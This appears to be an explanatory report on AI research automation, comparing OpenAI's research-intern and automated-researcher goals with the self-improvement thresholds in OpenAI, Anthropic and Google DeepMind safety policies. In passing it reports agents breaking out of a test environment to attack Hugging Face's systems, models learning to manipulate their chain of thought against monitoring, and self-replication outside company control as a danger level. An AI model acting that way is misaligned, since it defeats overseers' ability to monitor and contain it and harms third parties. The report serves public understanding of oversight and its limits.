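# Automated AI researchers as product goals and as safety thresholds

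## Why companies both pursue and guard against AI that does AI research

AI research automation means AI systems building better AI by choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Several of the companies that build the most capable models want more of it. OpenAI announced in its September 6 post *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Leading AI companies also publish safety policies in which they name levels of AI-driven research they consider dangerous and commit to a response. Companies therefore describe the same ability as both a goal and a danger. A company that meets its goal has not necessarily crossed its own danger threshold, and it may not have to stop if it has.

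### One cycle of AI research

A new model comes out of many smaller research projects, most of which go through roughly the same steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, maps those steps in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its tasks are too broad for studying AI research. For example, one task for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's version has six phases and more than sixty tasks.

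Suppose a team wants its next model to make fewer mistakes when it writes software. The project would run as follows:

1. Decide: research leads choose this project over others and allot computing power to it.
2. Design: researchers propose a change to the training method and specify an experiment that would test it.
3. Build: engineers write the code and assemble the training data.
4. Run: the team trains a trial model, watches for failures and keeps the hardware working.
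5. Analyse: researchers compare the trial model with the old one and ask whether the gain is real and would hold at a larger scale.
6. Communicate: the team writes up the result, and research leads use it when they next decide what to fund.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective, but the scale makes clear that a company can automate some tasks almost completely while people still do others.

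That is roughly the position in late 2026. In November, OpenAI estimated that coding agents working without human help had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A coding agent is a model with tools that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced at OpenAI between January and August.

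Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which agents built on its Claude models carried out most of the research cycle. They worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much the supervision closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In Epoch AI's terms, people handled Decide and the agents handled everything from Design onward.

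Full automation would include Decide as well. The step from "most" to "all" matters more than it may seem, because of a rule from computing called Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With 90% of the work done ten times faster, the overall gain is only about fivefold. Even if that 90% took no time at all, the gain could not exceed tenfold. Automating 99% lifts the ceiling to a hundredfold. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review became a new bottleneck. (Anthropic cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the true productivity gain.)

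### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve AI, and each improved system speeds up the next round. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an advanced enough machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

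People use the newer term, recursive self-improvement, loosely. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied it to "early signs" that AI was contributing to AI research at Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not reached that point. Recursive self-improvement has therefore begun only in the broader sense. Rapid acceleration could still come before full autonomy because, as Epoch AI notes, AI would probably give researchers a large boost well before it replaced them.

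There is some independent evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

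Some sceptics, including the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubt that a doubling would lead to an explosion. Anthropic lists several ways the trend could stall: returns to scale may diminish, chips and electricity may run short, and research taste (the judgement of which problems matter and which results to trust) may not come from more computing and data. On the last point, Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents now do well. The company thinks a stall is unlikely. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, told Axios there was a better than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

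### Why speed is a danger

The main worry is that new capabilities could arrive faster than people can test and oversee them. If a company gets a year's worth of improvement in six months, its evaluators have half as long to find out what the new model can do, and its engineers have half as long to build protections. The abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' (2026) report for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

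Oversight has a similar problem. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company's main bet for checking what its models are doing is to monitor their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without written reasoning.

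Today's AI models occasionally fail at alignment, meaning they don't act as people intend. Anthropic warns that under recursive self-improvement, where models build their successors, these failures could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Amdahl's law can make this worse, because human review becomes the bottleneck as AI speeds up the other steps of research. A company that removes that review to move faster may also lose a chance to notice that something is wrong.

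### Why companies want it anyway

OpenAI gives three main reasons for pursuing automated AI research in its September post. Automated research can lower the cost of advanced intelligence, so more people benefit from it. It could help with alignment, since "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". And more capable, aligned systems could secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. Anthropic hopes for enormous good in science and healthcare.

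Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The criticism is fair, although the argument holds together if one assumes that somebody else will build dangerous systems regardless. It then becomes an argument about competition, a motive Pachocki openly acknowledges. He writes that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier".

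Neither company presents acceleration as plainly desirable. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and asked whether the whole field should slow down as it neared recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, it wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" there. Pachocki doubts that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common. Anthropic would probably welcome a slowdown if rivals joined in and each could verify the others' compliance, but it argues that one laboratory pausing alone would mostly change who leads. Because both companies see reasons for everyone to slow down but disadvantages in going first, much depends on the rules each has written for itself.

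### Safety policies, thresholds and system cards

A safety policy is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, including Microsoft, Amazon, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The three most relevant here are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

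Such a policy centres on thresholds. A threshold is a level of some capability at which the policy requires a response, usually because a model that capable could cause severe harm without further protections, called safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists several kinds of safeguard: training a model to behave as intended, confining it to a sealed-off computing environment, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what it does.

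A recent cybersecurity case shows how these thresholds work in practice. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached Critical, the higher of the two threshold levels in its Preparedness Framework. This meant that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this rating. The rating required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place, and the company began to release the model within days.

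Outsiders learn about such judgements largely from system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models to give their safety tests and threshold ratings. They can also contain evidence on research automation. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The system card for another model, Claude Opus 4.7, gives the details of the method. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

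### How a goal differs from a threshold

Within one company, the people trying to build an automated researcher tend to be different from those preparing for its risks. At OpenAI, the top leadership is responsible for the goal, which Pachocki lists first among three priorities that he set out with the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Preparedness team maintains the safety framework. The team has advertised for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* to track "progress toward automation of technical staff", so that OpenAI knows how much to invest in alignment and security.

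The audiences also differ. A company uses a goal to tell the public, customers and possible recruits where it is heading. A threshold is meant for the staff who must decide whether a model needs more protection, and for the evaluators and governments who want to hold the company to that threshold. Goals direct effort toward something useful, while thresholds trigger precautions. A company therefore gains by announcing early that it has met a goal, but faces cost and delay if it finds that a model has crossed a threshold.

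Yet the company has final authority over both texts. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Such a revision could tighten or loosen the rules. Pachocki wants company policies to become "widely mandated safety bars", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

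### Three ways to reach a goal without a pause

A pause here means stopping training, further development or internal use, not just delaying a public release. For any of three reasons, a company could meet a research automation goal and carry on without pausing.

The product goal and the safety threshold may have different definitions. OpenAI's intern is a tool that carries out well-defined tasks for a person who directs it. A threshold might instead concern how fast a whole company's research is moving, or whether people are still needed at all. A system could then meet the goal and still fall well short of the threshold.

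A company may measure its goal and its threshold differently even when it defines them similarly. It might judge the goal by how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them, and the threshold by benchmark scores or staff surveys. Competent evaluators can also interpret the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

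Finally, crossing the threshold may not require a pause. A policy can require tighter security, closer monitoring or a written risk assessment while development continues, much as Astra's Critical rating led to stronger safeguards and then a release. Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions have been met. A policy that doesn't specify these things lets the company decide, after the threshold is crossed, that a weaker response is enough.

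## How companies define research interns, automated researchers and coding agents

The wording of a company's goal affects whether the company can reach it without triggering its own safety policy, because a loosely worded goal is easier to reach. OpenAI has reworded its goals more than once. In 2025 it set dates for both the research intern and the automated AI researcher, and in September 2026 it defined the intern in one sentence when it announced that it had one. Anthropic's closest equivalents to these goals are forecasts, and descriptions of work its models already do.

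### OpenAI's wording from October 2025 to September 2026

OpenAI (2025) shared its internal research goals in a livestream on October 28, 2025. Pachocki said the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of computing power. By March 2028, it wanted "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously.

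Pachocki said OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" on time, and recalled that it had set goals before and "missed them miserably". These were targets, which a company can set without being confident of meeting them, but The Information reported them as a "very specific prediction", and OpenAI later described them the same way. Altman told the audience at its developer conference in September 2026 that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

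In *AI progress and recommendations*, published nine days after the livestream, OpenAI forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The forecast was about what AI would be able to do, regardless of who built it, whereas the livestream set out what OpenAI was trying to build.

Heaven (2026) reported in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 the intern had become "an autonomous AI research intern", which he explained as a system that could take on a small number of specific research problems by itself. Pachocki told him that OpenAI wanted a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". The 2028 researcher would consist of many agents working together on problems too large or complex for people, in fields from mathematics and biology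 to business and policy. Pachocki said that people would still be in charge and set the goals, but that eventually there would be "a whole research lab in a data center".

In the livestream, Pachocki estimated that the models of the time could do tasks that take people about five hours, judging by contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. If "a few days" means three eight-hour working days, the goal required nearly a fivefold increase in task length in 11 months, or a doubling about every five months. The comparison is rough, because contest problems are much better defined than research and Pachocki gave no success rate for either figure.

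Pachocki explained the difference between the two systems further in a podcast that spring, which The Transcript Desk transcribed as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. When the interviewer asked how he would know that OpenAI had reached the intern milestone, Pachocki didn't name a test. He said he distinguished an intern from a fully automated researcher by how long the system could work autonomously and how specific its instructions had to be. An intern could carry out an instruction such as "I have this specific idea on how to improve the models". He did not expect any system that year to handle "Go improve model capability" or "Go solve alignment". He later added that anyone who wants an intern to build something larger still has to supervise it and recognise which pieces fit together.

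On September 6, 2026, OpenAI published the current wording in *Research acceleration*. The intern is "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", and OpenAI added that these include "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days". The automated AI researcher is a system that "can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". (Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI models.)

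| Date | Research intern | Automated AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Quite capable"; meaningfully accelerates OpenAI's researchers, using a lot of computing power | "Fully automated"; delivers larger research projects autonomously |
| March 2026 | "Autonomous"; takes on delegated tasks that would take a person a few days | "Fully automated"; many agents working on large problems in many fields, with people setting the goals |
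| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment |

The biggest change concerns autonomy. In March the intern was described as "autonomous" and the researcher as "fully automated". By September neither description used those words, and both included a human who directs or supervises. This is partly a change of emphasis, since Pachocki had said all along that people would set the goals. But it also makes the intern goal easier to meet, because an agent that needs correcting every few hours can work under human direction, though it is hardly autonomous.

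OpenAI also dropped acceleration from the intern goal. In 2025, the intern had to meaningfully speed up the company's researchers. In the September post, OpenAI reported a broad internal impression that agents were doing so, but a system could now count as an intern without speeding anyone up. This matters when comparing the goal with a safety threshold that depends on the pace of research. The goal did become slightly harder in one respect, because it now refers to tasks that take "a skilled researcher" a few days, which are presumably more demanding than tasks that take "a person" a few days.

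OpenAI gave no reason in the post for the new wording, but safety concerns may have played a part. According to Kahn, the post came out weeks after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In an essay published the same day as the post, Pachocki wrote that the main challenge in automating AI research was to do it in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

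### Reading the intern definition clause by clause

The phrase "a system that can carry out" describes an ability. It doesn't specify how often people must use the system, how much it can cost to run or how many researchers it must help. "Carry out" also limits the intern's role to execution, so it has to build, run and perhaps analyse an experiment, while people can still make all the decisions about what to work on. OpenAI described a similar division of labour in its own work, in which people still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

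"Well-defined" narrows the work further. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to train a small model with each of two data mixtures and report which one makes fewer errors on a given test. The request specifies what to change, what to measure and when the task is finished. If the researcher instead asks it to find out why the company's models are bad at planning, the agent has to work out what "bad at planning" means and which experiments would be informative. Much of the difficulty of research is in turning the second kind of request into the first, and under this definition people still do that step.

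The term is also vague, because OpenAI did not say how precise an instruction has to be or who judges that. When an agent fails, people can often argue afterwards that the task was poorly specified. An evaluator who excludes such failures will find a higher success rate than one who counts them.

"Research tasks" may be a broader category than it sounds. In the notes on its methods, OpenAI says it uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If "research tasks" means whatever those people ask agents to do, it could include fixing a broken computing cluster as well as testing a new training method. Both are part of AI research automation in the broad sense, but fixing a cluster is little evidence that a system can do science.

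"Under human direction" could mean that a person gives one instruction at the start or steps in throughout. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks fit the definition, and so would a three-day project that a system finishes alone. But a system that needs intervention and one that doesn't would have very different effects on how many people a company needs.

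The word "including" at the start of the last clause makes the definition easy to satisfy. The clause requires the system to be capable of some multi-day tasks, without specifying how many or setting a success rate. An agent that completed one such task in ten could qualify, as could one that completed nine in ten. News reports tended to omit the word. For example, Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, wrote that the agents could now handle well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which sounds like a claim about such tasks in general.

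Success rates matter especially when one task depends on another. Suppose a project consists of five multi-day tasks, each of which needs the previous one to have worked, and the chance of success is the same each time. An agent with a 90% success rate would complete the project unaided 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. At 50%, it would do so only about 3% of the time. A person who notices failures and has the agent try again can rescue many of these projects, so the lower the success rate, the more of the work falls under "human direction". The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human direction.

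"A few days" refers to human working time, and an agent may need more or less. In March, Pachocki said in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* that experiments that used to take him a week of coding could now be done by AI in a weekend, but that he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". Taken literally, his example already comes close to the September definition, because the work would have taken a skilled researcher several days and Pachocki was directing it. OpenAI still treated the intern as six months away.

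OpenAI most likely used a stricter standard internally than the one it published. It wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", which implies that some level of performance counted as success, but the post doesn't specify that level. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the target, defined it and judged the result itself. OpenAI also published the definition and the result on the same day, so outsiders could not apply the definition before the result was announced.

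Other standards were available. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern. His comparison is subjective, but it implies a rough rate, since the model has to be preferable for more than half of tasks. Tejal Patwardhan, who helps lead the later stages of model training at OpenAI, gave a clearer figure at the September conference. According to Constantin, she said the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. A definition based on that figure would specify the task length, the success rate and the amount of help allowed.

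### What OpenAI means by an automated AI researcher

The automated researcher has a later deadline and a vaguer description. OpenAI's September wording contains no task length, success rate or test. The system should "further progress", by an unstated amount, and enable "iterative improvements", presumably meaning that each advance helps with the next. That description is close to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI does not treat the two as identical, since it reported progress toward an automated researcher but admitted that it could not yet reach recursive self-improvement safely.

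The main difference from the intern is probably the change from "direction" to "supervision". OpenAI defines neither word, but directing work ordinarily means saying what to do, while supervising it means watching and stepping in when necessary. That fits Pachocki's explanation that the researcher would work for longer on less specific instructions. Kahn goes further and describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. This is a reasonable reading of Pachocki's earlier remarks, but OpenAI did not promise it in September.

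The September description covers both systems that need human supervision and systems that can work under it but don't need it. On Epoch AI's automation scale, the phrase "under human supervision" suggests level 4, where a person still approves the result, while the 2025 phrase "fully automated" suggests level 5. OpenAI would still reach its goal if it built a level 5 system and assigned someone to supervise it, though the supervision would then be a company practice and not required by a limit in the technology.

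In March, OpenAI's planned researcher was to work on problems across the sciences and beyond. In September OpenAI mentioned only deep learning and alignment, though it may still want the broader system. This narrower goal is the part that matters most for safety policies, because a system that advances deep learning helps to build its own successors.

### Coding agents are products, and the intern is a milestone

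Coding agents are the only one of the three that customers can already buy. Heaven describes OpenAI's Codex as an app that writes code as needed to carry out tasks on a user's computer, including analysing documents and making charts. Anthropic sells similar tools, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Such product descriptions list what a tool does but don't specify a level of research ability it must reach.

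OpenAI's Pachocki called Codex a very early version of the AI researcher, and in the spring podcast he expected it to evolve steadily toward more autonomy and longer running times. The intern may therefore never appear as a separate system. OpenAI can instead decide at some point that its coding agents have improved enough to deserve the name.

In its September post, OpenAI wrote of "having" an intern and "creating" a researcher, and its evidence came from agents that its own staff used. The post does not support The Decoder's report that the intern would ship in September, or TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, which treats March 2028 as the release date for a publicly available researcher. If a company built an automated researcher, used it to develop new models and never sold it, safety rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not cover it.

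### Anthropic's forecasts

Heaven reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he is building the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a data center". This ambition is similar in scale to OpenAI's research lab in a data centre, but it isn't specific to AI research. In a statement on the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Amodei forecast that AI of this kind would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. Anthropic came closer to defining automated AI research when it described recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, as a system building its successor with full autonomy. This is a much higher bar than OpenAI's description of an automated researcher, because the system must carry out the entire research cycle without a human director. Anthropic presented this as a possible future event, with warnings about what could go wrong,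 and not as a milestone to reach by a certain date.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at better than 60%. In issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) did not expect this to happen in 2026, but thought a model might train its successor end to end "within a year or two", at least as a proof of concept with a less capable model than the leading ones. He thought frontier models would be harder because they cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people. Clark based the forecast mainly on public research papers and AI companies' released products, so it is his personal judgement about the whole field and not a disclosure of Anthropic's plans.

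Statements of the forecast also differ in the event they describe. Lermen (2026) quotes Clark's 60% as the probability of "no-human-involved AI R&D", which is broader than a model training its successor. An AI system could run every step of training its successor, using a method people had chosen, while people still decided which methods to explore, so AI R&D would still involve people. Lermen also lists the forecast beside OpenAI's two dates and describes those dates as predictions by Pachocki. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target for a supervised system, whereas Clark's 60% is the probability of an unsupervised one by the end of that year. Listing them together makes the two companies seem to agree that AI research will be automated in 2028.

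Anthropic's statements about its current models are easier to compare with OpenAI's research intern. The agents in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models did more than OpenAI's definition requires, since they came up with the hypotheses themselves. If Anthropic had aimed to build a research intern by OpenAI's definition, it could plausibly have announced success as well.

### Google DeepMind and Sakana AI

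Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a coding agent that writes candidate algorithms, tests them automatically and develops the ones that score best. It has already helped automate AI research, since Google has used it to speed up part of the training of its Gemini models. It works on problems whose answers a program can score, a much stricter requirement than "well-defined" in OpenAI's definition. AlphaEvolve is a tool in use, not a level of automation that Google DeepMind has promised to reach. The company's broader ambition is even less specific. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Heaven in 2022 that he had started DeepMind to solve the world's hardest problems.

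In August 2024, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI presented its AI Scientist as a system for fully automatic scientific discovery. The system came up with ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran the experiments, and drafted papers about the results. However, it started from code templates that people had prepared, and its experiments were small. OpenAI's intern covers fewer steps, but it works on some of the world's most capable models.

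## How safety policies define dangerous acceleration of AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define how much AI-driven research they would consider dangerous, but they measure different things. OpenAI looks at how much help its researchers get from AI and how quickly one generation of models follows another. Anthropic looks at how fast AI capabilities improve overall. Google DeepMind has one level for speed and another for automation. All three have reworded their definitions, so it matters which version a company uses when it rates a model.

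### Which version of OpenAI's framework is in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2 of the policy, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI first applied it to o3 and o4-mini, which it rated below High in every category. Version 2 still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

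In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post from August 18, 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The post covers monitoring, alignment and security but doesn't give a new definition of dangerous self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from September 2026, still uses the High and Critical levels. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its newer training practices at the end of that month. Constantin reports that most of the Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, but OpenAI rewrote the self-improvement thresholds in 2025.

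In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. But when Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI had announced the rewrite and not yet published it. OpenAI hadn't committed to updating the framework first, but it still gave its first Critical rating under rules it had meant to revise by then. The same could happen with self-improvement, or OpenAI could change its definition of Critical in that category before any model meets it.

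### High: an assistant for every researcher

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company chose them because each could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement when its impact is equivalent to giving every researcher at the company "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' baseline in 2024. Research engineers mostly build, run and fix experiments, so a model could reach this threshold without choosing research questions or having original ideas.

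The word "impact" makes High a measure of uplift, meaning how much more people get done with an AI system than without it. A model that did very well on tests but that researchers hardly used would not reach High. OpenAI doesn't explain whether "every" refers to each researcher or to an average across researchers. If AI gave a fifth of the researchers the equivalent of five assistants each and the rest nothing, the average would be one assistant per researcher, but most researchers wouldn't have one.

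The fixed 2024 baseline keeps gradual improvement from going unnoticed. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, many small gains could add up to a large one without any single model reaching High. But researchers in 2024 already used AI to write code, so the baseline includes some AI assistance. The baseline also becomes harder to apply each year, as the company hires new people and changes the kind of work it does.

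OpenAI doesn't specify how much faster research would be at the High threshold, but one assistant per researcher would double the research workforce. Progress would probably less than double, because the extra workers would have to share the same computing power. If progress grew with the square root of the workforce, it would be about 1.4 times as fast. On the same assumption, the fivefold pace that OpenAI associates with Critical would take 25 times the workforce. The square root is only an illustration, but any similar assumption leaves a very wide gap between the two thresholds.

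High also plays a different role in self-improvement than in biology and cybersecurity, where a High model could itself help someone cause severe harm. In self-improvement, OpenAI treats High as a milestone which suggests that AI may be starting to accelerate its own development. The company wants to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by then, because it expects to need them at Critical. At High, the framework requires only tighter security.

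OpenAI can't directly observe what would have happened if it had given each researcher a human assistant, so it uses automated tests instead. For these tests it sets an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the real threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then weighs the scores alongside other evidence. It can order more research or recommend a rating, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A model could therefore pass an indicative threshold and still not receive a High rating.

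### Critical: a superhuman researcher or a fivefold speed-up

OpenAI describes a Critical model as capable of "recursively self improving", which it equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough for a model to count as Critical. The leading indicator, which appears before research accelerates, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator, visible only once the acceleration is under way, is a model that causes "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

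OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its model o1 to o3, and it suggests that a fivefold speed-up would shorten such a step to four weeks. This implies that the original step took about 20 weeks, which is close to the time between the full release of o1 in December 2024 and the release of o3 in April 2025. If the step is instead measured from the preview of o1 in September 2024 to the announcement of o3 that December, it took 14 weeks, and a fifth of that is less than three weeks. If it is measured from the preview of o1 to the release of o3, it took 31 weeks, and a fifth of that is about six weeks. The company's choice of dates could therefore make the test about twice as demanding.

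The lagging indicator also doesn't quite match the description it is supposed to define. A company could improve its models five times as fast while people still chose the experiments and approved the results. That research would not be fully automated, but the model would still be Critical under the framework's definition. This is sensible, since the danger OpenAI has in mind comes from speed, whether or not people are still involved.

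OpenAI worries that its oversight practices could fall behind new risks, including risks to human control of the AI system. In general, it reserves the label Critical for capabilities that could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, whereas High capabilities make existing threats significantly worse.

### What the 2023 beta counted as dangerous

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework as a beta on December 18, 2023. It had four levels, from Low to Critical, and placed AI research in a broader category called model autonomy. A model was High if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine learning tasks in a real production codebase and so take a significant step toward improving itself. It was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to train models with half the computing power. A model was also Critical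 if it could survive and copy itself outside the company's control.

The beta focused on what a model could do, while version 2 focuses mostly on how a model has affected the pace of research. The older Critical threshold was easier to test, because evaluators could give a model computing power and see whether it found the improvement. It was probably also lower, because an AI system could have met the beta's example by finding one such improvement by itself, even if it had little effect on how often the company produces a new generation of models.

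OpenAI said it made self-improvement a separate category because it posed a distinct risk of rapid acceleration that would be hard to track and could have severe, unpredictable consequences. It also said the tests for self-improvement differed from those for self-replication. OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in how it ran the framework.

Version 2 still mentions a model's ability to work for long periods without human direction, but only as a research category, which has no High or Critical threshold. Pachocki uses this ability to distinguish an intern from an automated researcher. A large gain in autonomy could therefore bring OpenAI much closer to its product goal without directly changing the model's self-improvement rating.

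### Objections to the wording of Critical

In May 2026, the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that the Critical threshold is too permissive, that its terms are undefined and that OpenAI judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

The objection about permissiveness is mainly about time. If research moves at five times its 2024 pace for *m* months, the company makes 5*m* months of progress at the 2024 rate. "Several months" has no fixed length, so the result depends on how one reads it:

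| Time at five times the 2024 pace | Equivalent progress at the 2024 pace | Generations, at four weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 months | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 15 months | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 6.5 |

Even on the three-month reading, OpenAI could build about three generations of models before the lagging indicator showed that the first was a problem. The LessWrong post assumes six months and gets "roughly" three years, slightly more than the 30 months the multiplication gives.

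Neither figure includes the progress made while research was speeding up. Suppose the pace rises steadily over a year from its 2024 level to five times that. It averages three times the 2024 level, so the company makes 36 months of progress in that year. Three more months at full speed add 15, for a total of 51 months of progress in 15 months. A threshold set at twice the 2024 pace, and applied as soon as research reached it, would take effect after three months, when the company had made only four and a half months of progress. Much of the delay comes from setting the threshold at a fivefold speed-up, and requiring that speed-up to be sustained adds more.

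The best reply is that the lagging indicator was meant as a backstop in case evaluations missed something. There are two routes to a Critical rating, and OpenAI labelled the other, a superhuman research scientist, as the leading indicator. If evaluators found that an agent was better at research than the best human scientists, OpenAI would have to rate it Critical immediately, even if it hadn't yet sped anything up. The framework also lets OpenAI act earlier, since it calls for extreme caution with models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, and for work on safeguards to begin once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

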